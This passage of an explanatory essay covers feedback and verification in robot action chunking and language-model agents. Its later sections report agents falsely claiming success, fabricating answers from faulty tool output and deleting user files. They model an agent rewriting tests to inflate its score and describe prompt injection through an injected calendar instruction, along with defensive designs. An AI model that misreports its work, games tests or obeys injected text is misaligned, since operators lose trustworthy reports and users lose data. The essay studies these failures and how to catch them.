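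In some other settings, a fixed delay didn't fully match chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to what they call implicit ensembling. A network that predicts 20 actions has learned 20 ways of choosing an action, one from the current image, one from an image a step old, and so on. A robot working through a chunk uses each in turn, so a fault in one affects only some of its actions. When the researchers instead chose the delay at random at each step, the policy matched chunking in every simulated and real setting they tried. Training a separate set of delayed policies and combining them often did even better.

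Zeng and colleagues put more weight on the demonstrator's memory. They trained policies on four simulated tasks, using at least 200 demonstrations and only the last two images as input. When they replaced demonstrators that relied on memory with ones that responded only to the present state, looking at every step became the best or nearly the best choice. On a furniture-assembly task, measures against compounding error, including a version of DAgger, changed the best chunk length much less.

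This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' result on Tool Hang, where the demonstrator responded only to the present state and longer chunks still helped. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the training set was small, which would increase compounding error. They also note that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time. Discarding its failures could have introduced a dependence on the past into the remaining data.

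If missing memory is the problem, one remedy is to give the policy a memory. Zeng and colleagues report that, with a long enough history of images, chunks stop helping and the policies that look most often do best. But Park and Levine found that giving their policies the last half second of states made them better at predicting the demonstrations and worse at controlling the robot. A policy that sees the past may learn to repeat its previous action, which is usually close to the right one. Zeng and colleagues used a network designed for long histories, which might explain the different results, but neither paper establishes this.

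### Do real policies meet errors that fade?

The theorem about chunks assumes that errors fade at a fixed rate, but it doesn't establish how often they do in the tasks robots perform. In a preprint, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, the independent researcher Goyal (2026) tests this assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks.

To see what happens to an error, the simulator runs the robot from the same state once normally and several times with a small error in its first movement, about the size of a trained policy's typical errors. The robot then carries out the remaining actions unchanged in the open-loop test, while in the closed-loop test the policy receives a new observation and replans at every step. The normal and disturbed closed-loop runs use the same random numbers, so chance variation in the policy's choices isn't counted as an effect of the error.

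Goyal fits the distance between the normal and disturbed runs, d_j, with

log d_j ≈ α + λ·j,

where j counts the steps since the error. A positive λ means that the error grows. A state counts as damping or amplifying only if the fitted rate would at least halve or double the error over the whole window, and if the sign of λ is statistically clear.

| Open-loop test | States that damp the error | States that amplify it |
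|---|---|---|
| Over 24 steps | 0 to 5.5% | 3 to 31% |
| Over 8 steps | 0 to 6.8% | 40 to 85% |

The ranges cover different tasks and sources of states and actions. Over 24 steps, most states fall into neither category. The two windows give different results because errors tend to grow quickly at first and then level off, so the average growth rate over a long window is closer to zero.

Zhang and colleagues' condition allows an error to grow by a factor of C before it fades, so the initial growth doesn't contradict it. The levelling off is harder to reconcile with their theorem, which requires the error to shrink afterwards. The error may have been shrinking too slowly for the measurement to detect. An error that shrank by 2% a step wouldn't halve in 24 steps, so Goyal would count it as neither growing nor shrinking. But at that rate, if the polynomial in the theorem equalled 10, the robot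 would need chunks of 114 steps, far longer than the 8 to 25 steps that these robots use.

Zhang and colleagues chose the Tool Hang task to show that chunks work where the environment damps errors, and the chunks did work. But Goyal found that in human demonstrations of the same task, only 1.4% of states damped an error over 24 steps, while 31% amplified it, the highest share in the study. The two papers used different policies and demonstrations, so Goyal's result doesn't directly refute Zhang's, but it does suggest that damping may not be the main reason chunks help on this task.

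The levelling off may occur because many robots receive relative commands, such as "move 1 cm to the left". A mistake in one command displaces the arm by the same amount until something corrects it, as when a stepper motor skips a step. A built-in controller that pulls the arm to its commanded position can't correct the error if that position is itself displaced.

Almost no states amplified an error in the open-loop test but damped it in the closed-loop test, where the policy could replan. With replanning, the growth often became too small or too uncertain to classify, and in other cases it continued. Goyal attributes this to training. The policies built for individual tasks had learned from expert demonstrations without deliberate disturbances, so they had little guidance on how to recover.

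Besides relying on simulation, the study follows only one error at a time and doesn't measure whether the robot completes the task. Two runs can move apart without either failing. For example, if a nudge makes the policy approach a cup from the other side, the distance between the runs grows, but the new approach may work just as well. So although the results show that replanning seldom returns a robot to its original path, they don't show that the robot fails to recover.

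### Varying the chunk length

If errors behave differently from one state to the next, a single chunk length is a compromise. *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (Lee et al., 2025) therefore varies the length. It starts from a common type of policy that predicts 16 actions and carries out 8. The policy draws its actions partly at random, so if it replans at every step, successive plans may not fit together and the arm can jitter or stall.

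So and colleagues compared the remaining actions in the old chunk with a newly planned chunk at each step. The two tend to agree while the arm is moving freely or carrying something, and to differ when it needs precision, such as when grasping an object. Their method keeps the old chunk unless reacting to the new image is worth the loss of consistency. A second technique steers the policy away from the actions it would have chosen from an older image. Together, the two techniques improved performance by about 23% over the standard policy. The steering worked best at a stronger setting when the surroundings were noisier, which fits the idea that fresh observations matter more when more can change between them.

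The comparison requires a new plan at every step, so the robot must still look at every step with this kind of adaptive chunking. The method only limits how often a new image changes what the robot does. Goyal's measurements suggest that a robot could instead shorten its chunks where it predicts that errors will grow. A network given only camera images and the robot's joint readings could partly predict whether a state would amplify an error, with modest to high accuracy depending on the task. Shorter chunks would help only if the robot's policy could correct the errors.

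### Learning how to respond

In the one-variable example, even if the expert and the learner look equally often and see the same deviation, the expert halves it at each step while the learner enlarges it by 10%. More frequent images would therefore help the expert but harm the learner. The experiments differ on whether the learner's errors come mostly from missing memory or from unfamiliar states, but in either case the policy receives an image and lacks the right response to it.

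Robots that copy people can do better by looking less often, because carrying out a chunk of actions without looking protects them from their own bad reactions. But the robot also can't respond to anything else that changes during the chunk, such as a cube moving along a conveyor belt while the robot reaches for it. Shortening an existing policy's chunks may not help either, if the policy has never learned what to do when the cube has moved. Before letting the robot look more often, an engineer should record how an expert recovers from disturbances or give the policy enough memory to account for what the expert did.

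## What happens when language-model agents do not check their actions?

Language-model agents often fail to run one extra command that would reveal a mistake. Some robots have the opposite problem and do better by looking less often, because they respond badly to what they see.

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, to move a set of coding files into a new folder. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) describes Gupta as a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware who was experimenting with AI coding and isn't a developer. The agent ran a command to create the folder, assumed it had worked, and went on to move the files, which disappeared. Afterwards, it wrote that the first command had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the later ones as successful.

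Gupta described the loss of his files in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which he published under the username anuraag2601. Mashable reached him through a matching profile on X. The AI Incident Database dates the loss to 21 July. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) traces it to a single failed command that the agent misinterpreted.

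It is less certain where the files went. The agent's explanation is weak evidence, since the agent had already been wrong about the same commands, and a commenter in the online discussion *Another AI fail* objected that the explanation doesn't make sense. It is at least possible, because in the Windows command line, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can give the file the folder's name instead, and a second file moved to the same name can replace the first.

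The first command should have created the new folder. Before moving anything, the agent could have checked that the folder existed by listing the parent folder, which takes a fraction of a second. Gupta named the lack of such a check as one cause, dev.ua reports. The agent could also have copied the files and deleted the originals only after counting the copies. On Linux, the move command has an option that stops with an error unless the destination is an existing folder, so the agent wouldn't have needed a separate check.

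### How often do agents report success falsely?

A false success is an agent's report that a task is done when it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted false successes in 9,876 public runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. At the end of each run, a program compares the state of the system with the correct result. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

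The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by confirming a refund it had never issued. On telecom tasks, the figure was only 3%. Most runs succeeded, so these false claims occurred in about 6% of all runs (616). If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false.

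In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also see and change the state of the system. If the agent claims to have fixed a phone that still doesn't work, the customer can say so, and the agent gets another chance to fix it or admit failure. This probably explains some of the difference. But Advani cautions that telecom is the only domain of this kind in tau2-bench, with 15 false successes, and that it may differ from the other domains in other ways.

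False success also varied by model, making up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it acts. In these runs, it tended to reason that the action should have worked rather than check the database.

Advani found a much higher rate in AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, payments and music, and write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. The agent had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a report. This figure comes from 2024 models such as GPT-4o, and it leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a report, so it isn't a share of all failures. Two further agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, whether or not they had succeeded, so their reports gave an operator no information about the outcome.

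When agents failed AppWorld tasks, they falsely reported success more often on easy tasks (88% of failures) than on hard ones (70%). On easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success made 23 requests on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. Before falsely reporting success on these tasks, agents typically read some data several times but changed nothing.

A model designing an object has even more chances to be wrong without noticing. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested four models on designing mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets, by writing code for computer-aided design (CAD) software. Each model attempted 13 tasks three times, making 156 attempts in total. When the models wrote the code in one go, without seeing the resulting part, they reported "done" in 153 attempts, and only 64.1% of those reports were correct.

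Of the 55 wrong reports, 33 were about code that produced no valid part, which anyone who ran it would notice. The other 22 parts looked fine but failed at least one requirement, such as the position of a hole. Six of them came from one bracket whose description could be read two ways. The 22 failures are the costly ones because a workshop could make the part before anyone measured it.

### Incomplete data that looks complete

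An agent that reads its tools' output at every step can still go wrong when that output is faulty. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made one tool fail in each run. The 2,100 runs covered nine kinds of fault, from a lost connection to a result with half its rows missing.

| Model | Correct answer | Confident wrong answer | No answer or admitted failure |
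|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |

In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000, but the true total was $48,750. The agent had correctly added up the data it received, but the tool had returned only half of the rows.

The kind of fault affected the results more than the model did. When a tool returned cut-off but plausible data, 38% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When the tool refused access, 15% ended that way, and in 78% the agent admitted failure or gave no answer. These faults also affected different tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they changed only what the faulty tool returned. Agents gave wrong answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 20% when it returned an empty result, and 16% when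 it explicitly refused.

When a tool returned incomplete or garbled data, agents seldom checked it. In 91% of these runs, the agent repeated the request at most once. Too few agents repeated it more than once to show whether that would help, and in this experiment the tool would have returned the same faulty data again. A better check would compare the data with a separate source, such as a count of the rows it should contain.

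An instruction to report missing data and never make up a value reduced confident wrong answers from 17% to 14% overall. It didn't help when the data was cut off, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats cut-off data as complete can follow the instruction and still give the wrong total.

Reasoning in writing helped the model. Without it, wrong answers rose from 17% to 26% overall, and from 38% to 52% with cut-off data. Reasoning can expose an inconsistency in data the agent already has, such as a list that stops halfway through the alphabet. But it can't reveal whether a refund is in a database the agent hasn't read, so these results are consistent with the long and misleading arguments of Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

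### An error message after an action that worked

Suppose an agent asks a server to send a welcome message to a new customer. The server sends it, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent receives a timeout error. If the agent treats the error as proof that the message wasn't sent, it repeats the request and the customer gets two messages. If the request were for a payment, the customer would pay twice.

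Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a remedy called verify-before-retry in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. After an unclear error, a program around the agent reads the actual state and repeats the action only if its effect is missing. They tested Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model in a simulator on two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. They ran each task 25 times at each of three fault levels. At the highest level, where more than a third of the actions could time out, agents that retried without checking caused duplicates in 72% of the account runs and 76% of the invoice runs. With the check, both figures fell to 20%.

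The first two figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents cause duplicates, because these agents were told to retry without checking. The agents that did check also attached a unique key to each request, which lets a server ignore repeats, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The differences were statistically significant in four of the six combinations of task and fault level.

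A smaller comparison supports the idea that checking matters most. On the customer task at the middle fault level, agents that only retried succeeded 58% of the time and caused duplicates 42% of the time. Agents that checked and retried if necessary succeeded 72% of the time and caused duplicates 28% of the time. Agents that checked but never retried did slightly better, with 80% success and 20% duplicates, though that small a difference could easily be due to chance. A retry can fix a real failure, but it can also go wrong itself.

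Checking didn't eliminate duplicates. Many online services keep several copies of their data, and a check made too soon may read a copy that doesn't yet contain the change, and so miss an action that worked. Mansoor and colleagues therefore let the check return "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the program waits and checks again if the result is "unknown".

The check must also test for the exact result the task requires. The customer task required exactly one welcome message, yet at the highest fault level the agents with the check scored 100% success while causing duplicates in 20% of runs. The scoring apparently did not penalize the extra messages. A postcondition such as "a message exists" is true whether there are one or two messages, so the program should test that there is exactly one.

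### Commands that succeed on the wrong target

Coding agents often edit a file they read several steps earlier. If someone has added a line at the top since then, and the agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52, the edit replaces the wrong lines. The editing tool reports no error, because the file still has lines 40 to 52.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often different ways of describing an edit go wrong, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. When the lines had moved down or up by one, edits by line number never produced the right result and silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that named the function to replace went wrong 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contain several functions with the same name.

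Edits that quoted the old text did not fail silently, as long as the tool required an exact and unique match. If the text had changed, the tool couldn't find it and returned an error, which was a signal to reread the file. An edit by line number has no such check when it is made and relies entirely on what the agent saw earlier.

The strict rule rejects many edits that would have been fine. When the files had changed, exact matching completed only 18% of the edits. A tool that accepted approximate matches completed 98% and put the other 2% in the wrong place without warning. For edits that changed two places at once, this error rate rose to 39% because each quotation was shorter and easier to confuse with other text.

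A command can also act on the intended target and still do something it shouldn't. In tau2-bench's airline tasks, the tool that cancels a booking checks that the booking exists, but not whether the airline's rules allow the cancellation, so an agent that misapplies the rules gets a normal confirmation. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of failures on these tasks left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error. The figure applies only to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It is higher than the 45% that Advani reports for airline tasks partly because it counts wrong databases whatever the agent said at the end, while Advani counts only failures in which the agent claimed success.

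Newer models can still lose files in a single command. The CyberSec Guru, a trade site, describes a case in which an error in a command's quotation marks caused Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Fable 5, to destroy data while clearing an application's cache. Without quotation marks, a computer may read a folder name containing a space as two names. The site refers to a GitHub issue that describes the incident.

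### How one mistake affects later steps

An unnoticed mistake stays in the agent's record of the task, and later actions rely on it. In the Gemini case, every move command depended on a folder the agent had never seen.

A mistake can also make unrelated mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models make more errors when the preceding text contains their own errors. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason before answering were much less affected. This may be because language models learn to continue text in the way it began, and text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

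Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake and a 5% chance at every later step. Over 100 steps, it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if the chance had stayed at 1%. A check that catches each mistake, and lets the agent correct it and remove it from the record, would bring the average back to 1. The check would then prevent errors at steps it never examined. The same effect might partly explain why *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on.

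Errors that the agent can see seem to do less harm. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agents that repeated a visibly failing request three or more times gave a confident wrong answer in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that repeated it at most once. They also found the right answer much less often (11% against 45%), but they usually admitted the failure. This comparison mixes different kinds of fault, so it doesn't prove that repeating a request makes an agent more honest. However, it is evidence against the idea that agents make up answers mainly because repeated failures leave them with fewer options.

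### Which checks work?

An operator can rely on the agent's report, have another model judge the run, read the actual state, or test an action before the agent takes it. The studies used different tasks, so the results in this table can't be ranked directly.

| Check | Result | Cost | Agents tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 64% of "done" reports correct on CAD tasks | None | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.7-Max |
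| Language-model judge | Best AUROC 0.64 on tau2-bench | About 4 seconds and a model call per run | Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| Measuring the result before reporting | 96% of "done" reports correct on CAD tasks | 13 times the input text, twice the output | Same four as for the agent's own report |
| Verify-before-retry | Duplicates cut from 72–76% to 20% | An extra read after each unclear error, and a test written for each task | Gemini Flash-Lite |
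| Testing a command before running it | 95.8% of invalid commands caught, 10% false alarms | About 2.5 milliseconds per command | None; artificial commands |
| Testing an action against company rules | Success up from 30% to 42% on airline tasks | No model calls, but hand-written rules | GPT-4o-mini, with a smaller test on GPT-5.2 |

### Self-report and judges

When the models worked on the CAD tasks without measurements, an operator could not have used their stated confidence to decide which reports to trust. Their confidence averaged 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Rodrigues and colleagues found that it still averaged 0.93 for parts that looked fine but were wrong. Once the models had to measure each part, confidence became a useful guide for three of them, but Qwen3.7-Max continued to report 1.0 regardless of the outcome.

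Advani tested language-model judges by having five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, read transcripts of tau2-bench runs and estimate whether the agent had completed the task. A judge's AUROC here is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real success as more likely to be complete than a randomly chosen false success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination of judge and instructions scored 0.64, and giving the judges the full task requirements didn't improve on this.

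The judges gave too much weight to confident wording in the agent's last message, and false successes usually end with such wording. A judge that reads only the transcript also can't detect a mistake that left no trace in it.

The best judge scored only 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks. The test set contained 100 false successes and 100 runs in which the agent admitted failure. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed the task. The right answer was "no" for all 200 runs, so a perfect judge would have rated them all the same and scored 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below 0.3 with two of the three sets of instructions, which means it rated admitted failures as more suspicious than false successes. It may still have recognized both as failures.

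As a cheaper alternative, Advani trained simple statistical classifiers on the words in tau2-bench transcripts. The one proposed for monitoring takes about a millisecond per run and scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The paper reports that when an operator reviews the most suspicious 10% of runs, this classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that about half of the runs in its test were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's. Reviewing 10% of the judge's test set could have found only about a fifth of its false successes, even if the judge had ranked the runs perfectly.

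The AUROC scores don't depend on this mix, so the classifier seems better than the judges. But its AUROC fell to about 0.7 or less when it was moved between airline and retail tasks, in either direction, and half of the runs it flagged in the 10% review were false alarms. The classifier learns which words tend to accompany false success in one setting, and it doesn't use the database.

Kaynar and colleagues had a similar problem with a judge in an early version of their monitor, a second model that watches the agent and can reject its answers. Of 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. They then moved most of the checking into ordinary code, which tests whether the numbers in an answer appear in any tool's output and recalculates sums and averages.

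The new monitor raised correct answers from 46% to 56% and cut confident wrong ones from 17% to 11%. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents used, and averaged more than six model calls per run to supervise about 11 steps. When data was cut off, it reduced wrong answers only from 38% to 32%. A total calculated from half the rows is consistent with everything the tools returned, so there was no inconsistency for the code to flag.

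### Reading the actual result

In the second part of the CAD experiment, the design software returned each part's measurements, such as its volume and hole positions, but not the target values, so the model still had to compare the part with its instructions. The model could report "done" only after seeing the measurements of its final version. The share of reports that were correct rose from 64.1% to 96.0%, and the share of attempts that produced a correct part rose from 64.1% to 77.6%.

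The timing of the measurements also mattered. Rodrigues and colleagues ran another version in which the models got the same measurements but could revise the code and report "done" without measuring the revised part. Only 67.6% of these reports were correct. The last revision was an unverified action, and measurements of the earlier code did not cover it. For two of the four models, the researchers ran this version three months after the other, so part of the difference may have other causes.

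They also tried giving the measurements to a separate checker, another copy of the same model. Its approvals were about as reliable (95.5% correct), but it held back 11 correct parts, and the agents produced no more correct parts than without any measurements. In this experiment, the agents used the measurements better when they received them directly.

An agent that has measurements may still fail to act on them. DeepSeek V3.2 designed a bushing (a hollow cylinder) with a hole that went only halfway through. Its final message mentioned the problem but still reported "done". A program that compared the hole's length with the required value would have blocked that report.

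Such a program detects only what its author thought to test. The researchers' first set of checks passed an 8 mm thick plate with holes 5 mm deep, although the holes should have gone all the way through. When they added tests for depth and other properties, they found 17 silent failures the first set had missed, more than a third of the total.

### Checking before the action

If an agent can't undo an action, a check has to come before the action to be useful. Reading the result afterwards would have shown Gupta that his files were missing, but it wouldn't have brought them back.

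Althoubi built a checker that tests a shell command before the command runs. It checks for malformed syntax, programs that aren't installed, and options the program doesn't accept. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. All the wrong rejections came from the options test, because the checker couldn't always extract a complete list of options from a program's help text.

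Four in five commands in this benchmark were invalid, which is surely far more than a working agent would write. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, then in 1,000 commands the check would catch 19 of the 20 invalid ones but raise 98 false alarms, so about five in six alarms would be false. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and giving a warning about doubtful options. Checking only for bad syntax and missing programs caught half of all errors with no false alarms. Nobody knows how well the check would catch real agents' errors. A small trial with a Claude model couldn't show this, because all 42 commands were valid.

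This check would probably have passed the commands in the Gemini case, since creating a folder and moving files into it are valid operations. For file operations, Althoubi proposes confirming that the path exists and is writable before acting, which would have stopped the first file move.

In the airline experiment, a short program read the booking before a tool changed the database, and blocked the change if the company's rules forbade it. With four rules enforced this way, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The program also returned the reason for each block, so some of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the block.

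Most of the gain came from a single rule about cancellations, which blocked 161 actions, all correctly. A rule about baggage blocked 42 actions, 40 of them wrongly. Reddy and colleagues conclude that operators need to audit each rule before relying on it. On retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, extra rules brought no improvement. An agent that is blocked also may not find a permitted solution. On one task, the agent kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts.

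### Do stronger models still need these checks?

None of these studies tested agents built on the leading models of October 2026. The study of faulty tools came closest, but it used Claude Opus 5.5 only to grade the answers. The airline experiment included GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same four rules. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive, because they didn't repeat it and the true gain could be close to zero. But the rules blocked at least one action in 43 of 250 runs, so GPT-5.2 still attempted changes that they forbade.

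The results on 13 CAD tasks give some idea of what to expect from better models. The stronger models made fewer false reports, but they still made some when they did not measure. Among parts that looked valid and that the model reported as done without measuring, about a third were wrong for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, the two weaker models on these tasks, and about one in ten for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Max. When all four models had to measure before reporting, the overall rate was 4%, and none of Sonnet's 39 parts was wrong.

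## When does feedback make an AI agent less reliable or less safe?

Feedback brings the measured value to the target, which helps only if the measurement is correct. In the CAD experiment, measuring each part made the models' reports far more reliable because the design software measured correctly. If the software had reported every hole as 2 mm wider than it was, the models would have made correctly sized holes 2 mm too narrow.

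### A tighter loop around a faulty sensor

Suppose a controller should keep a house 10 °C warmer than the air outside, but its indoor thermometer reads 2 °C too low. With r as the target, y as the true difference in temperature and d as the sensor's error (here −2), the earlier formula for a loop gain of L becomes

y = L/(1 + L) · (r − d).

| Loop gain | Measured difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|
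| 1 | 4.0 °C | 6.0 °C |
| 5 | 8.0 °C | 10.0 °C |
| 9 | 8.8 °C | 10.8 °C |
| 99 | 9.9 °C | 11.9 °C |

As the gain rises, the reading approaches the target and the house ends up too warm by nearly the sensor's full 2 °C error. A gain of 5 happens to give the right temperature, because the weak correction cancels the sensor's error. An engineer who looked only at the reading would see a shortfall of 2 °C, raise the gain and make the house too warm.

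Without feedback, a boiler 10% weaker than its designer assumed left the house only 1 °C below the target temperature. So in steady conditions, an agent does better without a sensor whenever the sensor's bias is larger than the error in the agent's model. Averaging a hundred readings cuts random noise to a tenth but doesn't reduce the bias. A second thermometer would reveal the bias if it didn't share the first one's fault.

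### Scores that an agent can change

An agent that works towards a score can often widen the gap between the score and what people wanted to measure. Economists call a version of this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A thermometer differs because its bias usually stays the same whatever the boiler does.

Suppose a coding agent has 100 minutes to work on a program that fails 100 tests, and its score is the number of tests that pass. Repairing the fault behind one test takes ten minutes, while rewriting the test so that it always passes takes one. In the time available, the agent could repair ten faults and pass ten tests, or rewrite all 100 tests and pass every one without fixing the program. If it tries both methods and continues with the one that raises the score faster, feedback will lead it to rewrite the tests. An agent that never saw the score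 and worked down a list of faults would have repaired ten of them.

The effect is more gradual when both kinds of effort have diminishing returns. Suppose the agent has ten hours and spends a hours on real work and b hours on work that only improves appearances. The real value is √a and the score is √a + k√b, where k is how easily appearances raise the score. The score is highest when a = 10/(1 + k²).

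| k | Hours of real work | Real value, as a share of the maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 89% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 71% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 45% | 7.1 |

The agent with the highest score does the least real work, so a developer who compared these agents by score would choose the worst one. Taking away the agent's permission to edit tests would lower k, but might not bring it to zero, because the agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

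### Results an agent stops seeing

Even accurate feedback can mislead an agent if the agent's choices determine what it observes. Suppose a commuter's usual route always takes 30 minutes. A new route takes 20 minutes on 60% of days and 40 minutes on the others, so it averages 28. The commuter tries the new route and returns to the old one for good as soon as the average of the new-route trips so far rises above 30.

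Each slow day puts the new route 10 minutes further behind the old one, and each fast day puts it 10 minutes further ahead. Let h be the chance that it ever falls 10 minutes behind from where it stands. That happens at once with probability 0.4. After a fast day, it has to fall back by 10 minutes twice, so

h = 0.4 + 0.6h².

The relevant solution is h = ⅔, so the commuter has a two-in-three chance of eventually giving up the better route for good. Someone who ignored the results and took the new route every day would do better on average.

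If the commuter's first trips on the new route are unusually slow, they go back to the old route and learn nothing more about the new one, so the wrong impression lasts. Unusually fast first trips don't cause this problem, because the commuter would keep using the new route and see its slow days. Trying the new route again now and then would fix the wrong impression, though it would mean some slow mornings. This is a form of the probing that Feldbaum's controllers do.

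### Text that carries instructions

Feedback can be wrong by accident, as when a sensor fails, but an attacker can also write text specifically to mislead an agent that reads it. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Any document the agent reads could therefore be used to take control of it.

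In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that the model may stay vulnerable and ask what the program around it can guarantee. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, so each of their designs restricts what the agent can do.

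The strictest design removes feedback entirely. For example, a customer service chatbot might translate each request into one of three actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order, without reading what the action returns. Hostile text in the results then can't influence the model.

A less strict design, called plan-then-execute, fixes the list of actions before the agent reads any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the assistant plans one tool call to read today's calendar and another to email John Doe's address. An attacker might have sent the user a calendar invitation containing the words "forward all emails to this address". The plan has no step for forwarding emails, and the user chose the recipient, so the attacker can't make the assistant forward emails or send the schedule to someone else.

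It can still change what the email says. The calendar's text goes into the body, so the boss might receive a false schedule or a link to a fraudulent website. The design also doesn't protect against instructions in the user's own request, which may include text the user copied from a malicious page.

Other designs limit how data can affect an agent's actions. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would have a separate model, without access to tools, read each file and return only "invoice" or "not an invoice". A malicious file could still be wrongly included in the email, but it couldn't make the agent send other files to the attacker.

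Each file can pass at most one bit of information to the part of the system that acts, while a page of free text can pass thousands, enough to spell out almost any command. But a few bits can still do serious harm, as the password example showed. If "invoice" triggered an automatic payment instead of an email, a single forged bit could cost the company money.

A related design uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an email address, for example, ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model can then write "send the report to the address under this label" without receiving the address. Instructions injected into the text therefore never reach the privileged model. However, an attacker who gets the quarantined model to return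 the attacker's address will receive the report, so this design needs a separate check on recipients.

This protection makes the agent less able to adapt. If the calendar tool returns an error, an assistant with a fixed plan may email the error to the boss, whereas an ordinary agent could try again. A fixed plan is impossible for some requests, such as "do whatever is on my to-do list", because the untrusted text has to determine the actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply plan-then-execute to three of their ten example applications, but not to a software engineering agent, which has to read error messages and documentation to decide what to do next.

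Whether a fixed plan's protection is worth the extra failed tasks depends mainly on how much damage a hijacked agent could do. Suppose a fixed plan fails on 10% of tasks because something unexpected happens, while an agent that adapts fails on only 2% but is hijacked once in 1,000 tasks. If a failed task does 1 unit of harm and a hijacking does H units, the fixed plan is better when 0.10 < 0.02 + 0.001·H, or when H is above 80. A hijacked agent that summarises articles would probably do less harm than that. One with access to a company's bank account could do far more, and attackers would also try harder to hijack it, so the rate wouldn't stay at one in 1,000.

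### Is an AI without feedback less dangerous?

The same trade-off between safety and ability appears in Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (2024), which argues that open-loop AI is less likely than closed-loop AI to threaten humanity's existence. An open-loop machine that makes paperclips can't improve itself. Someone has to notice that it is falling short and improve it, and can then ask whether it should make more paperclips at all. A closed-loop machine can observe its own output and improve itself without anyone considering that question.

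Worley therefore proposes restricting AI that can change its behaviour without a training process that involves people. He suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs. He guesses that this would make people perhaps 20% safer, but he doesn't derive that figure from anything.

An open-loop system can do some optimisation itself. A planner with a good model can search through millions of plans before it acts, then carry out the best one without checking the results. If the model is accurate, that plan may need no correction, as in a blindfolded Rubik's cube solve. But an open-loop agent can't respond to a command to stop, so someone has to cut its power or access.

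Worley himself raises several objections. No physical system is perfectly open-loop, and two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when each one's output becomes the other's input. A closed-loop AI could be mistaken for an open-loop one until nobody could control it. Open-loop AIs can also become dangerous through improvements that people will keep making.

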